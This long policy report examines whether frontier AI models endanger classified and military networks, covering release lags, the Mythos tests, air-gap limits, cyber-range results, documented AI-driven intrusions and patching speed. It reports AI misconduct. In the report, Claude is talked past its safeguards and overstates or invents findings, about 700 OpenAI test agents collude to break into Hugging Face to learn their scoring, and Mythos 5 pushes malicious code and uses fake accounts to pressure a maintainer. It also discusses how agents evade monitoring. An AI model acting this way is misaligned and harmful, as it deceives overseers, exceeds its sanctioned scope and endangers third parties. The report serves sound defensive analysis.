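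People can build a better harness months after a model's release, so an estimate of the repair window that counts the lag from release dates would miss the improvement. But Booz Allen compared Sonnet 5 with a harness to Mythos without one. Mythos would presumably also do better with one, so the test doesn't show that weaker models catch up when both have good harnesses. Sonnet 5 is also a closed American model, and Booz Allen has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, though it thinks fully capable combinations already exist.

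The firm expects most of the 18 models to reach Mythos's level within six months. It published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has a commercial interest in customers taking that forecast seriously.

### What could slow them down

Chinese developers have been renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, so they have not had to import them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year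 or more if it loses this access entirely.

Less frequent releases would make some repair windows much longer. If a developer publishes a model every six months, and each one matches the closed models of five months before, an ability that appears in closed models takes 5 to 11 months to become openly available, depending on when it appeared. If the developer publishes once a year, the range is 5 to 17 months. The real effect would be smaller, because several Chinese companies publish strong models and a defender has to worry about whichever comes first. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights before the rule took effect, so the latest lag estimates can't be used to measure the rule's effect.

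Developers can delay or weaken their own models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. Neither step seems to have gained defenders much time. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges and refused none of AISI's tests.

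American companies could also get better at detecting distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies that build their models through distillation may not be able to keep up as detection improves. The administration promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate against them. A commentary in Lawfare called these measures underwhelming. By December the measured lag had not grown.

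### Undisclosed models and teams that are already skilled

The open-weight lag is roughly the longest that a capable state has to wait, because it can download any model the public can. It may already have something better. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before the public could download it, and China's intelligence services could presumably have asked for a copy. People in China can also reach American models directly, as they did through the accounts used for distillation, although the filters should stop many requests for help with attacks.

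It is harder to judge whether China has a secret model well ahead of the ones its companies publish. Alex Stamos and his fellow signatories thought in June that it probably did. One reason to doubt this is that training such a model takes many advanced chips, and leading Chinese companies have had to rent theirs abroad. These companies would also have less reason to copy Claude if a better Chinese model were available to them. But their copying is weak evidence, because an intelligence service with such a model might well keep it from them.

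Foreign intelligence services also had skilled hackers long before they had AI. In August, FBI and NSA's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned about one China-linked group. A team like this may already know about some of the flaws that a restricted model finds, in which case the agency has no chance to repair those flaws before an adversary learns of them.

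Suppose a classified network has 1,000 serious flaws and a foreign team has found 20 of them by hand. A restricted model finds 500, including 10 of the 20. If the agency repairs all 500 before the team gets a comparable model, it removes half of the flaws the team can use now and prevents a much larger increase later. The agency can't tell which 10 the team already knows about, so it has good reason to move quickly even if the lag turns out to be long.

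Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had nearly caught up, so the dispute over access to Mythos no longer mattered much. That claim is too strong for criminals and smaller states, who mostly depend on what they can buy or download and had to wait about five months for something like Mythos Preview. It is closer to the truth for the states most likely to attack classified networks. Hospitals and water companies can plan around a lag of four to seven months with some confidence, but operators of classified networks should assume they have less time, or no time at all for some flaws.

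## Do the test results carry over to classified and military networks?

A lead of a few months over adversaries helps only if American models can find flaws in the systems that agencies want to repair. UK AISI's test ranges can't show whether the models can do this, because the institute chose the software, gave the models network access and mostly left out defenders. US intelligence agencies have tested Anthropic's Mythos on real classified systems but have not published the results. The public accounts come from a senator, a few unnamed officials, and a journalist who corrected his article.

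### What Mythos did on classified systems

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by mid-April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 11 June, Senator Warner told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner wanted the government to require testing of frontier models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case.

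The Economist later quoted the remark, and social media users wrongly claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The article's author, Shashank Joshi, posted a clarification, which International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* dates to 21 June. Straight Arrow quotes him as saying that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. The point about conditions seems to have been his own inference. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that Joshi also wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official described the work as a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses.

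The official who spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June said Mythos had found flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them that quickly. The official also said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) pointed out that this account rests on one unnamed person. Joshi's source may be the same person, so the two corrections may not be independent.

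The accounts agree that testers used Mythos on highly sensitive government networks and that it quickly found flaws, but they differ on whether it broke into those networks. Warner's account is second-hand, and he may have missed the distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The officials are probably closer to the facts, but they had a reason to play down the result, because admitting that a commercial model could break into nearly every classified system would embarrass the agencies and encourage their adversaries.

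If Mythos only found flaws, "almost all" is much less surprising. If a network has 200 machines and the model has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw on each, it would find at least one on about 98% of such networks. Many of those flaws could be on machines that hold nothing important, or be unusable without an administrator's password.

Even on the modest version of the claim, these systems contain flaws that a frontier model can find, and evidence from outside the exercise supports this. The Next Web reports that Mythos had earlier found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Classified networks use products like these, so they very likely have similar flaws.

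Officials have said a little more since June. In August, the New York Times reported that senior NSA officials thought it would be much harder to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems without Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of that article, describes the use of Mythos as "experimental" and says it includes testing the military's network defences. The article is better evidence than Warner's remark that the model finds flaws worth repairing, because it concerns continuing work rather than a single exercise. However, the officials were defending their access to Mythos against a Pentagon ban on Anthropic's products, so they had reason to stress how useful it was.

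The same article reports that tests were under way of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. This suggests that the agency did not yet know how well the model could attack a hardened network from outside. A successful test on the agency's own networks would not have shown this if the testers had started inside them.

The administration evidently takes the danger seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it told AI companies in August that in its reviews it would check whether new models could break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The NSA has a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency will therefore probably learn much more about this than the public will.

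### Details that nobody has disclosed

Several missing details would change what the Mythos test implies.

| Detail | More worrying if | Less worrying if |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The model began outside the network with no login details | The testers gave it an account, source code or a map of the network |
| Other tools | It used only tools that any attacker could get | It used the NSA's own hacking tools |
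| Human help | The testers set a goal and left it alone | Experts chose the targets and corrected its mistakes |
| Defenders | A security team was watching and tried to stop it | Nobody responded to alarms |
| Systems tested | There were dozens, including command systems | There were a few, or they were copies built for testing |
| Meaning of "broke into" | It read secret files or took control | It found a flaw that might have allowed this |

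Joshi's source described the targets as internal networks, so the model probably started with some access. Red teams are made up of skilled attackers, so it probably had expert help. The model was probably Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5, because the red teams got it through Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 until June.

If these guesses are right, the exercise resembled an experiment missing from the published uplift trials, in which an expert team uses a strong model on a real network. But there was apparently no control group. Warner's contrast between weeks and hours may have been a comparison with human testers, or just a figure of speech. If it was a comparison, and "weeks" meant two working weeks and "hours" meant one working day, the model made the team about ten times as fast, a far larger speedup than in any published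 trial.

Unlike most of the caveats, the model's age suggests that the results understate what AI can now do against classified systems. Much stronger models have followed Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best on AISI's tests in December, would presumably find and exploit more flaws in the same systems.

### What isolation does and does not prevent

If the testers started inside the network, they did not have to get onto it, which Jake Williams of IANS considers the main obstacle.

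Isolation blocks remote scans and logins. It also makes an autonomous model much less effective, because in a long attack the model tries things, reads the results and changes its plan. A model running in a foreign data centre can't do this if the network sends nothing back.

An attacker can get around the lack of a connection in several ways, and AI changes each of them differently.

A disloyal employee already has a login and physical access to the building. Most insiders aren't hackers, so they can usually take only what their own accounts let them see. A model could help them reach more, and one may be available even on a network isolated from the internet, because the military has put frontier models on its classified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon had used a version of Claude adapted for classified networks and has almost entirely replaced it with other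 companies' models. These models presumably have filters and keep logs, and one that only answers questions is less dangerous than an agent that can run commands.

Isolated networks still need software brought in from outside, and a removable drive that carries an update can also carry malware. In 2008 an infected flash drive put malicious code on both classified and unclassified US military networks. AI does little to help an attacker get the drive into a machine, but it can make the malware on it more capable. The attacker can use a model beforehand to write and test exploits against commercial products that the network is likely to run.

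Suppliers offer a similar route on a larger scale. In 2020, thousands of organisations installed an update to SolarWinds' network-management software in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code. The code contacted outside servers for instructions. On a fully isolated network, it would have arrived but received no instructions, so the attackers would have had to decide in advance what it should do. This is difficult if the network contains custom software that the attacker has never seen, and a model would have the same problem.

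The controlled gateways between networks of different classification have to read files from the less trusted side, and a flaw in the software that reads them could let malicious code through. A gateway that only lets data in may not stop an attacker who wants to disrupt a system, because the attacker may not need to get anything out.

Isolating a network does little to stop an attacker who is already inside, though it may keep stolen data from leaving. It can even help the attacker, because isolation slows updates and so leaves more old flaws in place.

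A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement between people who want urgent repairs and sceptics who trust hardened networks. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5% chance each year of getting onto a particular isolated network and, once inside, a 30% chance of reaching what it wants. Its overall chance of success is 1.5% a year. If using an AI model raises the second figure to 90%, the overall chance triples to 4.5%, even though access is no easier. The sceptics are right that the risk to this network is still low. But for a service that targets 20 such networks independently, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 26% to 60%.

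The risk is the chance that an attacker gains access multiplied by the chance that they succeed once inside, so halving either one lowers the risk equally. If stricter control of removable drives would halve the chance of access in a month, and halving the chance of success inside would take two years of repairs, operators should follow the sceptics' advice and restrict access first.

A breach in November is some evidence that separating networks protects classified systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that intruders broke into an unclassified system connected with the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. A person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were not affected. This is an early, anonymous account, and intruders can go undetected for a long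 time. The breached system may itself have been a national security system, since the legal definition covers systems that involve intelligence activities even when they hold nothing classified. If it was, the case also suggests that not all national security systems are isolated.

Many military systems are not isolated from the internet. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's March hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton described the internet access points and browsing protections at the boundary of the Pentagon's network. Stanton runs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which builds and operates much of that network.

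### The condition of military systems

If an attacker gets in, much depends on how old and how well maintained the internal machines are. At the March hearing, Senator Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's chair, said the Pentagon had long cut its information technology budgets to pay for more immediate priorities. He described the result as a technical debt problem "of historic proportions" in hardware and software, and said adversaries were taking advantage of it. Senator Jacky Rosen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also referred to a backlog of technical debt.

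Katherine Sutton, who is responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon, has made a similar admission. DefenseScoop reported in May that she said the department had "a lot of tech debt and a lot of legacy systems". She said that taking days or weeks to fix vulnerabilities would no longer be acceptable, and that defenders would need to act in minutes or seconds. The department still has to upgrade many of the systems that this goal covers.

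These statements are consistent with the case for urgent repair, but they are not audits. Rounds and Sutton both want faster modernisation, and people who want money or attention for old systems have a reason to describe them in the worst terms. Neither statement gives the number of unpatched machines or distinguishes classified networks from others. The statements are still some evidence of these problems, because officials would normally prefer not to reveal them to adversaries.

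The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. The people responsible for another system had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. By 2021, the office thought that the Pentagon had improved its guidance and testing.

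This evidence is old and can't show how secure any weapon is now. But some of the weapons under development then are in service today, perhaps with some of the same flaws.

The old audit also makes the Mythos result less surprising. If two people without AI could take over a weapon system in a day, a red team with a frontier model should be able to find flaws in a classified network in hours. The speed may be partly due to weak systems rather than an extraordinary model. This strengthens the case for repairing the systems, but it also suggests that they needed repair before the models arrived, and that something other than secure software, probably restricted access, has been protecting them.

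The Pentagon is trying to rely less on its outer boundary. Stanton told the committee that perimeter defences stop known attack methods, while "zero trust" is meant to detect and contain new ones. A zero-trust network checks that every request is allowed, even if it comes from a user or machine already inside the network. That would make it harder for a model to move from machine to machine with stolen passwords, as models often do in cyber ranges. Stanton called his agency's version, Thunderdome, "proven", but he is responsible for it, and in March the agency was still moving other parts of the department onto the network that uses it.

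### Models against working defences

If controls like these work, their effect should be visible in tests with active defenses. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, most of them dead ends for an attacker. Some of the networks have antivirus software and honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders. In selected networks, an AI defender watches for signs of intrusion, such as repeated failed logins, and responds to them. Some machines restart periodically, so an attacker who has not set up a way back in loses access.

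OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks that follow the first foothold, roughly twice the share of the next model. This rose to 46.3% when the researchers gave it details of specific weaknesses, so a good deal of the difficulty was in finding the right path.

The models were unreliable. On one network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made exploit and failed, but on another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Models also wasted effort on machines that had no usable weakness. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords needed to enter the next system. Liu and colleagues note that an experienced human tester would have made that search.

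The defences had mixed effects. When antivirus software detected and deleted a malicious file, the models could alter the file and quickly regain their foothold. But they also repeatedly triggered honeypots and warnings in the logs. Dividing the network into segments, which IANS recommends for systems that are hard to update, slowed GPT-5.5 but did not keep it out of the inner segments. In one run it crossed three segments by reusing stolen credentials and building tunnels between machines, but it never found the login details it needed to finish the attack.

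These results support the sceptics' claim that established controls still work, but less strongly than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues' main results do not compare the same networks with the defences on and off, so it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the defences. Each run also had a limit of two hours and 500 steps, and a patient attacker would continue for longer than two hours. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, needed more than five hours for its fastest success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

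The models in the study are also several generations old. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy showed that by December defenders could not rely on automated defences alone to stop the best model. Models' ability to hide seems to have improved more slowly, judging by Irregular's evasion tests.

On a monitored network, each wasted action gives defenders another chance to detect an intruder. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that a defender acts on. An intruder who needs 20 actions would go undetected 36% of the time, while a model that takes 60 actions because it explores many dead ends would go undetected less than 5% of the time. For an operator who can't patch quickly, better monitoring could therefore reduce the risk from autonomous attacks more than fixing a few more flaws would.

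An alarm helps only if a defender acts on it. The 2018 audit described a test in which a system correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it. On a network like that, a model that set off alarms would do nearly as well as one that avoided them.

A foreign intelligence service can also use the model to find flaws and plan a route, while an experienced operator chooses the few commands to send. The noise in these tests is reassuring about autonomous attacks, but it is a poor guide to how visible an operator working with a model would be.

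## What do recorded attacks show?

Recorded attacks avoid two of the main weaknesses of test ranges, because in a real attack the intruders have to find their own way in and the defenders can respond. But outsiders can rarely check what happened, because usually one company or agency holds the evidence and publishes a summary.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Its report two months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company called GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers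 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and named no victims.

Claude carried out 80 to 90% of a large-scale cyberattack by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing.

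If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could attack 5 to 10 times as many targets, provided nothing else limited them. But it is unclear what the percentage measures. If it is a share of commands, the model's thousands of routine scans would all count as work, while a person's decision about which ministry to attack might take only a minute and matter more.

Anthropic also says Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time Claude saved them.

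Critics, including the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations need to look for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders could not confirm who was responsible or how many attacks had succeeded. Other critics doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that ordinary users found erratic. By autumn 2026 that doubt was harder to defend, because other companies were documenting similar campaigns with other models.

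### The theft of Mexican government data

The second major case seems to have involved one person rather than a state. In February 2026, the Israeli security startup Gambit Security reported that an unknown user had written prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic banned the accounts.

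Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* gives an early count of ten agencies and a financial institution as victims, including the tax authority, the electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility. In April, Gambit published a fuller account, which Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) summarises. It counts at least nine public bodies, hundreds of internal systems and 195 million stolen records, and says the attacker combined manual work with AI.

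Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records can't each describe a different living resident. Mexican authorities also denied the breach. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes the denial but treats the theft as real. Anthropic's ban supports the claim that someone misused Claude but doesn't confirm how much data they took.

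### Ministries and defence companies in autumn 2026

Most of the later cases involve ARTEX, an open-source program that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 to help organisations test their own defences. An operator sets a goal, and AI agents divide it into steps, run the tools and choose what to do next. The code was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but many people already had copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some consoles belonged to researchers and authorised testers.

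CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the best-documented campaign. CrowdStrike, an American security company, attributed it to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda, which ran ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and one other commercial model. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably broke into a third, and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. Its American targets included defence, semiconductor and nuclear organisations.

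Reports differ on how often the group succeeded. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. The headline of Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gave 140 compromised targets. "Compromised" can mean anything from one stolen password to full control, which may explain the gap. Out of 200 targets, nine is a success rate of about 4.5% and 140 is about 70%. The lower figure is safer to use for serious intrusions.

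CrowdStrike's evidence is unusually good because the attackers sometimes left their control server exposed, and the company recovered transcripts of the agents' work. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a person directed the agents, which avoided machines with monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the limit UK AISI set for The Last Ones. The institute's step counts may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker can get from the same model. The comparison is rough, because agents reread the same text many times and the two totals may count this differently.

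Microsoft blamed a second Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, for attacks through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group had broken into government, aerospace, defence and other organisations since September. Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, so a security team that reviewed its logs each morning would have found the intruders only after they had that access.

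American intelligence agencies were among the later victims. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that the November breach of an unclassified system reached the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as well as the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The system analyses public material for intelligence. People familiar with the case believed that the hackers had used ARTEX, which is partly why investigators suspected China. But anyone could download ARTEX, so its use is weak evidence of who did it.

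Canada's foreign ministry discovered on 25 November that intruders had breached its online system for issuing export permits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that about 125,000 documents were affected. The foreign minister said only that the activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026)), and the government named no culprit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026) notes that the permits cover military goods. An application presumably names the seller, the buyer and the equipment, which a foreign spy would want to know even though the database is unclassified.

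Nearly all of these attackers seem to have used familiar weaknesses. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that such tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. One possible exception is a case reported by Amazon, in which Chinese hackers using Cairn, a similar tool, apparently found a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Google had seen attackers use Cairn against American aerospace companies.

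Italy's cybersecurity agency described a more automated attack, in which a team of six AI agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours without human help (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). From the first machine, the agents reached others that had no direct internet connection. The machines were still connected to each other, so the agents did not cross an air gap, but many internal government systems are no better protected.

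### Two attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI's monitoring evidently did not stop the attack early, since so many agents took part.

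In a UK AISI test the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI reported that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model did not attack less often.

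Neither incident is known to have affected a classified network. Both are still relevant to the military's use of frontier models on its classified systems, because an air gap doesn't keep out an agent that the operators installed themselves.

### What AI adds for an expert state team

Chinese state groups reached sensitive networks before AI agents were much use to them. In February 2024, American agencies reported that one group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, largely by using valid accounts and tools already on the machines. Greig (2026) recounts in *Microsoft* that another of these groups, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine telecommunications companies and allegedly gained access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. A Department of Homeland Security memo later said Salt Typhoon had also extensively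 compromised one state's Army National Guard network during 2024.

Expert teams evidently did not need AI to get into networks like these. Neither group is known to have relied on frontier models for the intrusions, and the models of the time could not have done much of the work. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of fewer than two of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

Salt Typhoon has since adopted ARTEX, and is one of six groups in Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) that used the program to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance and password attacks. The program probably helps such teams mainly by letting them attack more targets. At Vapor Panda's confirmed success rate, a team that could work through only ten organisations by hand in 11 days would expect to break into fewer than one. A careful human team would probably succeed more often,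 but it would need a 90% success rate to match the nine confirmed break-ins.

This speed makes an attack easier to detect. Microsoft found that ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and that defenders can recognise it by bursts of unusual traffic from a single source. Volt Typhoon succeeded by staying unnoticed for years. If a group like that used a model only to prepare its attacks, investigators would find little or no trace of AI.

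### Why the public record is incomplete

An AI developer can monitor only its own models. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in any developer's records. Vapor Panda's transcripts became available because the attackers were careless. The use of programs like ARTEX is also easier to identify than the use of a chatbot for help, so the public cases probably overrepresent users of noisy, ready-made tools.

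Victims have reasons to stay quiet, and governments often protect them. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, and CISA's alert does not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

Success rates are especially unreliable. Failed attacks are often easier to notice because a successful intruder may stay hidden for years, which lowers the recorded rate. But organisations investigate damage more thoroughly than blocked logins, which raises it. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Vapor Panda's 4.5% success rate and Switzerland's 80% are based on cases found in different ways, and neither is a good estimate of how often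 such attacks succeed.

Attacks on classified networks are the least likely to become public. Suppose each successful attack had a 10% chance of being reported in the press. If there had been five, there would be a 59% chance that none had been reported. The NSA's internal classified network was down for days in November, and officials said that a cyberattack was not the cause, but outsiders cannot check this.

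Some errors instead exaggerate AI's role. Greig's article on AI attacks lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but does not say the hackers used AI in each one. ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) describes a serious loss of personnel data, but the breach should not count as an AI attack without evidence that AI was involved. Security companies, which supply many of the reports, also benefit when customers worry about AI.

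### Frequency, skill and choice of targets

Attacks by AI agents on governments have almost certainly become more common since 2025, though nobody has published a count. By November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Greig reported that incident-response firms had told Reuters they saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. In late September, Martin had found no rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. If the firms' figures are typical, the increase came within about two months, but these firms see only the organisations that call them for help.

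The evidence is mixed on how much skill attackers still need. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, and Italy's agency reached a similar conclusion. However, Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language criminal forums were still asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. The best-documented break-ins at ministries and defence companies came from state-linked groups that had been active since 2021. This fits the trial evidence that skilled people gain mostly speed, although novices who use agents badly may be harder to find in the records.

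State groups have mostly kept attacking the same kinds of targets. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda probably used the ARTEX program to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. Attackers have also used ARTEX against banks in Japan and South Korea, which are expected targets for people seeking money. These cases count against the idea that AI will lead spies to target whoever is easiest to break into instead of sensitive governments.

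The public record also gives some support to the sceptics who trust hardened networks. In the public cases, attackers got in through cloud accounts, web applications and other exposed systems, and none shows an AI agent breaking into a classified or air-gapped network. Such break-ins could have been kept secret, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that these networks are safe. The evidence of danger is much stronger for the unclassified systems that foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and defence companies use every day, some of which may legally be national security systems.

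## Can vulnerabilities be repaired faster than they are exploited?

Most of the recorded attacks by AI agents relied on familiar weaknesses, so the result often depended on whether the defender had dealt with them in time. Frontier models have made flaws much quicker to find, but repairing a flaw takes several more steps, most of which still depend on people.

### From discovery to installation

Flaws must be found before they can be repaired. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos, reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large amount of internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

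Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. For the open-source software that Anthropic scans, six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Most of the candidates they check are real, but people still have to check them, and Anthropic calls this the "rate limiting step".

By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This works if 90 days is long enough to write the patch. If maintainers receive far more reports than they can handle, some vulnerabilities may become public without a fix.

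Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity bug that Mythos Preview found, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. A person still needs to review each patch, because AI-written patches can introduce new security risks (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

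The operator carries out the last two steps, testing the patch and installing it. A model can help write and run the tests, but it can't shut down a system that people are relying on. Many operators therefore wait for a maintenance window, a scheduled period when they can take the system offline.

The claim that defenders with good models can outpace attackers is most convincing for a company that writes, runs and updates its own software. An agency that runs other companies' products on a classified network has to wait for the supplier to release a fix, and then for its own approvals.

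### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to figures Anthropic released in October, as reported by The Hacker News. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, but outsiders can't check that estimate. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 129,000 the partners have repaired.

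The record is better for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each flaw from discovery to patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the dashboard's figures from when it first appeared in May.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
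| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

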